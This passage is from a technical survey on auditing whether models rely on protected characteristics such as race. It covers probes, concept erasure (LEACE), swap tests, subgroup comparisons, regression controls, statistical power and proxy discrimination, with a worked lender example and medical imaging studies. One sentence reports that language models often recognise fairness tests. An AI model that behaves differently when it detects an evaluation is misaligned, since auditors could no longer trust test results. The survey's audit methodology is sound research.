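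Suppose every path to the output passes through the layer the auditor examines, and no decoder of any kind can predict A from that layer. The outputs are then statistically independent of A, so the two groups receive the same distribution of scores. However, changing A could still change individual outputs.

The lender's combination model is a counterexample. Suppose its last hidden layer consists of income and a number D, which is 1 if A and the application channel S differ and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for half of each group, so no probe on this layer can predict A better than a coin toss. But changing an applicant's A always changes D and moves her score by 0.2. The auditor can expose this by giving the probe S along with the activations, because S and D together determine A.

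### Race in chest X-rays

The best-known dispute over whether models use the information they encode began with *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98.

Obvious explanations didn't account for the networks' ability to recognise race. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together with 0.65. The networks still recognised race after a filter had removed every structure visible to a radiologist, and in most cases one ninth of the image was enough.

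These networks may still be detecting characteristics that correlate with race, rather than race itself. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, could not reproduce such accurate predictions of race, and suggests that its networks predicted race indirectly, by predicting characteristics known to differ between racial groups. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), later research on chest X-rays found that technical settings, such as the position from which the scan was taken, contributed greatly to race recognition.

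Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to predict race, which shows that the scans contain the information but not that a disease detector uses it. They nevertheless wrote that medical models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They inferred this from their results and earlier reports of unequal error rates, and acknowledged that their own study had not established any new disparity. They also found that a probe could predict race from the activations of a disease detector.

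In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a probe is good evidence that a model uses the information. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions using CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They then froze the network and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race, which amounts to a linear probe. They did the same with three comparison networks. The table shows the probes' AUCs for each racial group.

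| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Classifier of everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph classifier was never trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Yet the probe predicted race from its activations about as well as from the disease detector's. General-purpose visual features seem to be enough for the probe to predict race.

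Without such a comparison, it is easy to read too much into a probe's score. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.77 for predicting race from a disease detector trained on CheXpert, and takes this to confirm that the model encodes demographic information "despite not being trained to do so". The statement is true, but a probe would also predict race from the photograph classifier.

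The comparison doesn't show that the disease detector ignores race either, since its final layer might use information about race that almost any network would pass on. Glocker and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the detector used this information by training another network to predict disease, race and sex together. The new network detected disease no better than the ordinary detector, but they note that this could also happen if the ordinary detector had already learned to recognise race.

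Glocker and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. In the ordinary disease detector, the main direction separated scans with and without disease. The racial groups largely overlapped along it, with a significant difference in only one of three comparisons. However, the detector's scores for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, were distributed differently for Black patients. They report no strong evidence that the detectors use race, but warn that their methods could miss weak associations.

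They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity: it catches every model that uses race but may also flag models that don't. Their experiments support the claim about specificity, but the claim of 100% sensitivity is too strong, because no probe on the last hidden layer of the lender's combination network would catch its use of A.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded the opposite in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, finding that medical imaging models do use demographic shortcuts. They trained many disease detectors with different settings, then measured how well a probe could predict a demographic characteristic from each detector and how much the detector's error rates differed between groups. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of disease and characteristic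 they highlight.

Yang and colleagues concede that a model may encode a characteristic without using it. The encoding and the gap could be correlated even if the models don't use demographics, because some settings might increase both. Their better evidence is that some training methods meant to remove demographic shortcuts, including one that discourages a network from encoding the group, narrowed the gaps while disease detection stayed about as good.

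*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of intervention systematic by varying how strongly a model encodes a characteristic, from hardly at all to very strongly, and checking whether measures of fairness change consistently with the strength of the encoding. This comes closer than a single probe to testing whether the model uses the characteristic. But if the auditor varies the encoding by retraining, she produces new models and learns more about the training procedure than about the model already in use at the hospital.

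### Erasing the information

To test a finished model, an auditor can remove the information from its activations, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They erased properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that a probe's success at decoding a property was a poor guide to whether BERT used that property in its predictions.

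Erasure can distinguish the two lender networks that gave identical probe results. Removing A from their last hidden layer means replacing every applicant's postcode value with the average, 0.5. The scores of the network that gives the postcode no weight don't change, while every score from the proxy model moves by 0.1. As with shuffling, the auditor should compare outputs rather than accuracy, because erasure would make the proxy model more accurate if repayment depended only on income.

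In a real network, information about A is usually spread over many activations. One approach is to train a linear probe, remove the direction it relies on, and repeat until linear probes fail. *LEACE* (2023) replaced this loop with a single calculation:

r(h) = h − Σ^½ Q Σ^−½ (h − μ).

Here h is the list of activations for one case, μ is its average over all cases, and Σ records how the activations vary together. The formula first rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. The matrix Q picks out the direction in which the two groups' averages differ. The formula removes that direction and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no characteristic, it removes at most one direction.

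After the edit, both groups have the same average activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) explains that, as a result, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives the same answer for everybody. Among linear edits with this guarantee, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. But the guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the edit. If a developer trains a linear probe on those same data and it performs at chance, that result follows mathematically from the edit and is not evidence about new cases.

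The guarantee also doesn't cover flexible probes. *LEACE* includes a variant for when the auditor knows everybody's A. It subtracts the part of each activation that A predicts. In the lender's network, it replaces the postcode value P with P − 0.8(A − 0.5). The average is now 0.5 in both groups, but applicants with A = 1 have a value of 0.6 or −0.4, and the rest have 0.4 or 1.4. A flexible probe could learn these four values and identify A every time, whereas the original postcode identified it correctly only 90% of the time.

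Kim, Kim and colleagues used a similar subtraction on 230,697 chest X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026). They took activations from six networks that had not been trained on these scans and fitted a linear classifier to them for each of ten findings, such as pneumonia. They then removed one patient characteristic at a time from the activations, fitted new classifiers and measured how far the AUC fell.

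| Characteristic | Probe's AUC | Average fall in AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing the characteristic that was easiest to decode barely changed the model's performance, whereas removing heart failure, which was harder to decode, reduced it the most of all 24 characteristics. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in these falls, and adding the probe's score explained hardly any more. Removing race also barely changed the average gap in AUC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

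These results are good evidence against treating a probe's score as a measure of use, but they don't show that a deployed classifier ignores race. Kim and colleagues fitted a new classifier after each removal, so it could compensate with whatever correlated information remained. This is like retraining the lender's model without A. Flexible probes could still predict sex and race after the removal, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91, so they describe their measure as one of linear use. When they tried a nonlinear form of erasure on five of the characteristics, sex and race still mattered least.

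Erasure can also remove too much. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma trained a probe under conditions that made it as easy as possible to learn only the features that express a concept, but the probe still gave weight to other features. Erasing a concept with such a probe can damage information the model is allowed to use and leave some of the forbidden information in place.

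LEACE works from group averages and doesn't need a trained probe, but it has a similar problem. Suppose income were associated with A, and the last hidden layer of the lender's network contained only income. Even if the association were weak, LEACE would replace everybody's income with the average, and every applicant would get the same score. The auditor would see a large change in the output even though the model bases its scores on income alone. A layer with many activations would usually lose less, because LEACE removes only one direction.

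He and colleagues prove a general conflict of this kind. When A is associated with the outcome a model is meant to predict, an edit can make A undetectable to linear probes either in the whole population or among people with the same outcome. It can't do both while preserving the linear information about the outcome.

They illustrate this with a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. After they applied LEACE to the activations for a set of X-rays, an attacker who saw only the edited activations was worse at identifying patients with tubes than someone guessing from the diagnosis alone. Yet the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues also designed a single edit, applied identically to every scan's activations, that removes the average difference between patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis group. This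 edit recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE.

A change in output after erasure is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than it looks. The auditor can compare it with the effect of removing random directions. This comparison shows how sensitive the model is to damage in general, but not whether she also removed permitted information that accompanies A. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that if a model does its task equally well after the information is removed, it didn't need that information, but a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that it did.

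### Hiring decisions by language models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, combined swap tests with edits to a model's activations. They asked language models to screen job applicants, and varied the race and gender that the applications suggested. With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove the differences between groups. The differences returned when the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. The models then favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

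An audit that used only the simple prompts would have reported a false negative. As with the lender's cutoff, a change in selectivity can be enough to reveal reliance that was already there. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models often recognise fairness tests, and realistic details may also make a prompt look less like one.

Karvonen and Marks then found directions associated with race and gender in the activations of models with public weights, and neutralised them while the models made their decisions. This greatly reduced the differences between groups, including under the realistic prompts. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they left the rest of each model unchanged, so the result is better evidence that its original decisions depended on those directions. It doesn't show that the directions represent only race and gender, because a name that suggests race may also suggest social class. Outside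 auditors can't make this edit to commercial models whose weights are secret, though they can still run the swap test.

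## Comparing results across held-out groups

An auditor who can't open a model or query it may still have a record of its outputs. She can use the record for a subgroup test, which compares the model's outputs or errors across groups of cases kept out of training. There are two kinds of subgroup test. A group comparison divides the cases by A and looks for a difference in scores, decisions or errors. A broken-link test divides them by whether a cue that usually indicated the right answer in training still does. For example, if most waterbirds in the training images were in front of water, the auditor can test the model on waterbirds in front of a forest.

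### Gaps between groups

For the lender, demographic parity means approving the same share of each group:

Pr(approved | A = 1) = Pr(approved | A = 0).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to this condition. A lender could meet it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it approves the same share of each group. The condition also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. They propose equalized odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. It requires the decision to be independent of A among people with the same outcome, so the lender must approve the same share of each group's repayers (the true positive rate) and the same share of each group's defaulters (the false positive rate).

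The table applies both conditions to the lender's three models. It assumes that an applicant repays with probability 0.4 + 0.4I and that the lender approves applicants who score above 0.8.

| Model | Gap in average score | Approved, A = 1 | Approved, A = 0 | Repayers approved, A = 1 | Repayers approved, A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| Proxy | 0.16 | 45% | 5% | 60% | 7% |
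| Combination | 0 | 25% | 25% | 33% | 33% |

The proxy model adds 0.2 to the scores of 90% of applicants with A = 1 and 10% of the rest, so the gap is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. A group comparison therefore detects the proxy model, which passed the swap test, but misses the combination model, even though swapping A changes every score it gives.

It can also miss the direct model. Suppose only 25% of applicants with A = 1 have high incomes, compared with 75% of the rest. Income then lowers the first group's average score by 0.2 relative to the other's, the bonus for A raises it by 0.2, and both groups average 0.6.

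Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because they use only the outcome, the decision and A. They prove that no oblivious test can always distinguish between the ways a decision came to depend on A. For instance, if the postcode matched A perfectly, the direct and proxy models would produce identical records.

### When the gap comes from income

Suppose the lender uses a fourth model, whose only input is income and whose score is 0.4 + 0.4I. If 70% of applicants with A = 1 and 50% of the others have high incomes, the average scores are 0.68 and 0.60. The gap is 0.08, even though the model receives neither A nor the postcode.

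Whether relying on income is acceptable depends on the rule the auditor is enforcing. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two legal doctrines in the United States. Disparate treatment concerns decisions made with a discriminatory purpose. Disparate impact concerns practices that harm a protected group without justification, whatever the purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, regardless of the company's motive, because the requirement excluded many Black employees and had little relation to job performance.

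A rule against using A would permit the income model. Under a rule against unjustified gaps, the lender would have to show that income predicts repayment as strongly as the score assumes. Here it does, since high income raises both the score and the chance of repayment by 0.4. If high income raised the chance of repayment by only 0.1, prediction would justify a gap of 0.02, and the other 0.06 would come from giving income too much weight. (How large a gap the law tolerates is a matter for the section on which evidence is enough.)

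Someone could still object that the difference in incomes results from past discrimination. The lender's records can't settle this, because the objection is about why incomes differ and whether a lender should have to compensate for that.

### Controlling for other variables

An auditor can separate the effect of income from that of A by comparing applicants with the same income. With many variables, she would usually fit a regression, which estimates the gap that remains among people who match on all of them. The next table shows each model's gap in average score when 70% of one group and 50% of the other have high incomes.

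| Model | No controls | Controlling for income | Controlling for income and postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Proxy | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Combination | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Without controls, the income model appears to favour applicants with A = 1. This is omitted-variable bias, in which leaving a legitimate factor out of the analysis creates an apparent effect of A. Controlling for the postcode causes the opposite error with the proxy model, hiding the whole 0.16. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this included-variable bias. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

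The zero in the last column is still the correct answer to the narrower question of whether the proxy model reads A itself. So an auditor needs to decide which sense of reliance she is testing before she chooses her controls.

Jung and colleagues propose controlling for a single variable, the estimated risk that the decision is meant to address. They applied this to records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer may frisk a stopped person if he believes the person is carrying a weapon. Police frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black and 58% of the Hispanic. Jung and colleagues estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon from everything recorded before the frisk, including race, and compared people with similar estimates.

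| Controls | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to White pedestrians |
|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | about 2 |

Controlling for everything shrank the disparity partly because the records include items such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but barely predict weapons. Controlling for risk enlarged it because an estimated 2.7% of the White pedestrians were armed, compared with 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians.

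The risk estimates come only from people officers frisked. Officers might also have noticed something relevant that they didn't record. Jung and colleagues calculated that the disparity would persist even if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

But this method doesn't test whether the decision-maker used race. Jung and colleagues also simulated frisks whose probability depended on the other records but not directly on race. When they controlled for all of those records, they correctly found almost no difference between the groups. When they adjusted for risk instead, the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers responded to things that correlate with race and don't predict weapons. This disparity is unjustified, but an auditor would be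 wrong to report it as proof that the officers used race.

### Unequal base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have a given outcome, such as repaying a loan. When two groups have different base rates, a model that applies one cutoff to everybody will generally have different error rates for them. The income model illustrates this if the lender approves scores above 0.6, and so approves everyone with a high income.

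| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of repayment | 68% | 60% |
| Applicants approved | 70% | 50% |
| Repayers approved | 82% | 67% |
| Defaulters approved | 44% | 25% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |

The model gives applicants with the same income the same score, and its scores equal the true probabilities of repayment in both groups, but it still violates equalized odds. High incomes are more common among applicants with A = 1, both those who repay and those who default, so the lender approves a larger share of both than in the other group. Hardt and colleagues cite a more general result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that scores that are accurate in this sense within each group do not, in general, satisfy equalized odds.

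Hardt and colleagues show how to remove the difference by setting a separate cutoff for each group and, if necessary, making some decisions at random. This requires knowing each applicant's A, so a lender that isn't allowed to use A can't adopt the remedy. It also means that a model that passes an equalized-odds test may have passed because it uses A.

Comparing repayment among approved applicants, as in the last row, can also mislead. Jung and colleagues imagine White applicants with either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants with either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that approves everyone above 90% applies the same standard to both groups, but its Black borrowers repay more often. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the bank held Black applicants to a higher standard.

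### Breaking the link between a cue and the label

If a model learned to use A because A predicted the outcome in its training data, its accuracy should fall on data where A is unrelated to the outcome or predicts the opposite outcome. The table extends the direct model's earlier squared-loss figures to the other models. A = 1 raises the chance of repayment by 0.2 when the link between A and repayment holds and lowers it by 0.2 when the link is reversed.

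| Model | Link holds | Link broken | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Direct | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Proxy | 0.194 | 0.21 | 0.226 |
| Combination | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The direct model appears to perform best until the link breaks. The test also detects the proxy model, because the postcode still matches A for 90% of applicants. It does not detect the combination model, because that model's loss never changes.

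*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the best-known test of this design. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds had a water background and 95% of landbirds had a land background. Only 56 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test images, half the birds of each kind had a water background and half had a land background.

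The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A network that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time on images like those in training, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network that averaged 97.3% with the groups weighted as in training, but scored 60.0% on its worst group. A network trained to recognise blond hair, which was rare among men in its training data, averaged 94.8% and scored 41.1% on its worst group.

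The groups must be held out because, in training, both networks classified at least 99.9% of examples correctly even in their worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found the same pattern in other networks, which had often memorised the exceptions. Average accuracy is also a poor warning sign. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

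More recent results depend heavily on whether the training data contain exceptions to the correlation between the label and the input the model should ignore. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained networks with and without the 240 Waterbirds images in which the background doesn't match the type of bird.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy with exceptions | Without exceptions |
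|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Training with the birds' outlines supplied | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Their own method, which pastes training birds onto new backgrounds, reached about 92% with no exceptions in the training data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also reports more than 90% under this condition. So developers who know that the background is the problem can now largely prevent a model from relying on it.

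General-purpose models that had not been trained on Waterbirds did worse. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, scored 70.6% on its worst group even though it was instructed to ignore the background. CLIP, which matches images to captions, scored 31.5% on its worst group. But CLIP classified only 60.0% of all test images correctly, so it may simply be bad at telling these birds apart.

Papers disagree about whether a large accuracy gap between groups shows that a model relies on the cue. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy "a strong indicator" of such reliance. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) disputes this for CounterAnimals, a collection of easy and hard animal photographs in which the hard ones are meant to test atypical backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard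 ones, but the paper attributes only 6.23% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% of those on the hard ones to the background. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and the hard photographs also differed in pose.

These percentages come from their own attribution method, so some of the doubts about heatmaps apply to them too. Even so, the objection to comparing different photographs is sound. Agarwal and colleagues also generated images of the same objects against twenty backgrounds, which is closer to a swap test. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 percentage points, though it hardly changed for some kinds of object and fell by more than 50 points for others. So CLIP does seem to rely on backgrounds, even if the drop on CounterAnimals is weak evidence of it.

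An auditor can make a similar edit to text. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained a language model to answer factual questions with a web search and maths questions with a Python interpreter. The factual questions came with a pair of formatting tags. When the tags appeared on a maths question, the model searched the web.

Good performance on one broken-link test is weak evidence about a model's reliance on other cues. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared 22 training methods. The best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. On ImageNetBG, a test of background reliance, standard training produced almost equal accuracy in every group, so there was no real worst group to examine. They argue that the difficulty of such a test depends on how strongly the cue predicts the label and how easily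 the network can learn each of them. Worst-group accuracy can also change with the mix of cases within a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), it fell by about 34.7% for one method when the mix within the minority group changed.

### Groups that nobody recorded

The makers of Waterbirds chose the background of each image, so the dataset has a label for every background. But medical images often contain groups that nobody thought to label. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

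One network detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. He then labelled the drains in the test images. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure looked reassuring because 80% of the cases had a drain, but untreated patients are the ones who most need a diagnosis.

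The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, since the two groups of patients might differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reduces this doubt by comparing only small collapses. Classifiers built on several medical image models mostly did well when a drain was present and no better than guessing when it was absent.

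Reviewing a model's mistakes depends on somebody noticing a pattern in them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two alternatives. In the first, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label them. The researchers used this approach and found that a hip fracture detector caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. However, the list can omit a group, and new treatments can make it out of date.

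A computer can also cluster the images by their activations and look for clusters with many errors. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters didn't separate the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to one possible reason: training encourages networks to discard irrelevant details of an image, so the activations may not contain the information needed to find the subgroups.

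Automatic searches of recorded characteristics also vary in reliability. In simulations described in *FairTree* (2026), the search program SliceLine never found the planted disparity at its default setting and found it in at most 36.2% of runs after tuning. The paper's own method did better.

An auditor who knows which group she wants but lacks the labels can infer them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a classifier to find chest drains, tested it on 60 images, and discarded the X-rays on which it was uncertain. Errors in such labels can distort the comparison. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found that MedCLIP, a medical image model, had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. That gap seems small, but some of the drain labels came from a classifier, and three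 of the five images the researchers inspected by eye showed a drain despite a "no drain" label.

In the lender's case, an auditor without records of A might infer A from the postcode, which predicts it correctly 90% of the time. She would measure a gap of 0.16 for the direct model and 0.2 for the proxy model, and wrongly conclude that the proxy model produces the larger gap between the real groups.

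### How many cases a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group. Detecting the difference between approval rates of 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 applicants per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Comparing true positive rates takes more, because only people with the outcome count. If 10% of patients have a disease, the auditor would need about 15,600 patients per group to detect the same difference in how often the model catches it. By contrast, one changed output can be enough in a swap test.

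Real audits often have far fewer cases. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing clinical risk models, divided its patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 held-out patients, enough to detect a gap of about 11 percentage points between rates near 50%. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Intersections of groups often have few cases. Even if there were no real gaps, testing all 78 subgroups at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms on average.

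*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. A lender that rejects half of all applicants will reject everyone in a group of four about 6% of the time by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 15 percentage points in simulated data. Its test detected the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the group and 95% of runs with 120. The paper recommends treating a gap that fails the test in a small group as unresolved rather than absent. If auditors suspect harm in such a group, it advises them to examine how the decision procedure works and which inputs it uses.

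## Reliance through proxies

After A is deleted from a lender's records, the other inputs still reveal information about it. In the earlier retraining example, applicants repaid with probability 0.3 + 0.4I + 0.2A, and the best model without A was 0.32 + 0.4I + 0.16P. Least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error, gives the postcode P a weight of 0.16 even though it has no effect of its own on repayment.

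A equals 1 for 10% of applicants with P = 0 and for 90% of those with P = 1, so the best prediction of A from the postcode is 0.1 + 0.8P. Replacing A with this prediction gives the new model, 0.3 + 0.4I + 0.2(0.1 + 0.8P), where the coefficient of P is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The same argument works for any number of inputs. Suppose the outcome is

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + β_A A + e,

where e is noise that is uncorrelated with every input. Write the best linear prediction of A from the permitted inputs as γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + … + γₙxₙ, and let r be the error of that prediction, which is uncorrelated with the permitted inputs. Substituting for A gives

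y = (β₀ + β_Aγ₀) + Σⱼ (βⱼ + β_Aγⱼ)xⱼ + (β_A r + e).

The last bracket is uncorrelated with every permitted input, and this condition identifies the least-squares solution. Without A, the weight on input j is therefore βⱼ + β_Aγⱼ, where β_Aγⱼ is its share of A's old weight.

The two groups' average scores differ by 0.2 under the old model and by 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128 under the new one. In general, the share of A's contribution to the gap that remains equals the share of A's variance that the permitted inputs can predict, here 0.8² = 0.64.

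Deleting the postcode as well may not help. Suppose the form also records the applicant's school, which matches A in 90% of cases and is unrelated to the postcode within each group. With both inputs on the form, least squares gives each a weight of about 0.098. If the lender deletes the postcode, the weight on the school rises to 0.16.

### Four versions of a retailer

A group comparison would detect the gap of 0.128, but a proxy can also influence decisions without producing a gap. Datta and colleagues show this with four versions of the retailer that markets baby products. Pregnant customers buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion, other customers buy alcohol or camping gear, and all four products are equally common. Pregnant customers are as likely as other customers to look at advertisements.

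| Version | Who gets the advertisement | Changing the pregnancy entry | Comparing pregnant customers with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Customers whose prescriptions show a pregnancy | Output changes | Gap |
| Inferred use | Buyers of vitamins or lotion | No change | Gap |
| No use | Buyers of vitamins or camping gear | No change | No gap |
| Masked use | Buyers of vitamins or lotion who look at advertisements, and buyers of alcohol or camping gear who don't | No change | No gap |

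In the masked version, the retailer hides its targeting by also sending the advertisement to people who will ignore it. If half of all customers look at advertisements, half of the pregnant customers and half of the others receive it, and the association with pregnancy disappears. This is the lender's combination model with a proxy in place of A. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes the same scheme at a bank that infers race from zip codes and hides it by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one.

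The swap test and the group comparison give identical results for no use and masked use. Changing a customer's purchases doesn't distinguish them either, because purchases affect the advertisement in both. However, an auditor who suspected that looking at advertisements mattered could compare the groups among customers who look. Of these customers, all the pregnant ones and no others get the advertisement under masked use, while half of each group gets it under no use. With hundreds of inputs, the auditor would probably not know which comparison to make.

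### Looking for the proxy in the program

For this reason, Datta and colleagues define proxy use by the steps inside the model. They treat the model as a program and split it into an intermediate computation and the rest of the program, which takes that computation's result as an input. The model has proxy use of A if some intermediate computation both predicts A and influences the output. In the masked version, checking whether a customer bought vitamins or lotion does both. In the no-use version, checking whether she bought vitamins or camping gear influences the output but carries no information about pregnancy.

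The result and A must each predict the other. If the result only had to predict A, a customer's whole purchase history would count as a proxy because it reveals pregnancy. Almost any large set of inputs reveals some protected characteristic, so this weaker definition would prohibit most models.

Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues also measure the two properties by degree. The association between a result X and A is

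d(X, A) = 1 − [H(X | A) + H(A | X)] / H(X, A).

H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows A, and H(X, A) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 0 if X and A are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It falls quickly as mismatches between X and A appear. For example, the lender's postcode matches A for 90% of applicants, but its association with A is only 0.36.

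A computation's influence is the probability that the decision changes when the auditor replaces the computation's result for one person with its result for another person chosen at random. In the lender's proxy model with a cutoff of 0.8, this replacement changes the postcode value for half the applicants, but it changes the decision only for those among them with high incomes, so the influence is 0.25. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if a single computation has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

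### Why the outputs are not enough

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of when a model uses A, if based only on the model's inputs and outputs, can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable. First, a model uses A if A is one of its inputs and changing A can change the output. Second, a model that uses A still does after a programmer replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives that input's value. Third, adding an input that never affects the output doesn't change whether the model uses A. Fourth, a model whose inputs are independent of A doesn't use A.

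The lender's form provides a counterexample. A and the application channel S are independent, and D is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model receives D and A and approves the applicant if they differ. Changing A alone changes the decision, so this model uses A. If we replace D with its calculation from A and S, the model still uses A by the second property. But D and A differ exactly when S is 1, so the new model approves everyone with S = 1 and ignores A. By the third property, a model that receives only S must also use A, which contradicts the fourth property.

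Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the result depend on how the program is written. Another option is to give up the second property, on the grounds that the new model treats applicants the same whatever their value of A. That seems reasonable if the rule is only about who gets a loan. But Datta and colleagues have in mind a rule about what a system may infer and act on, and their choice fits that kind of rule better.

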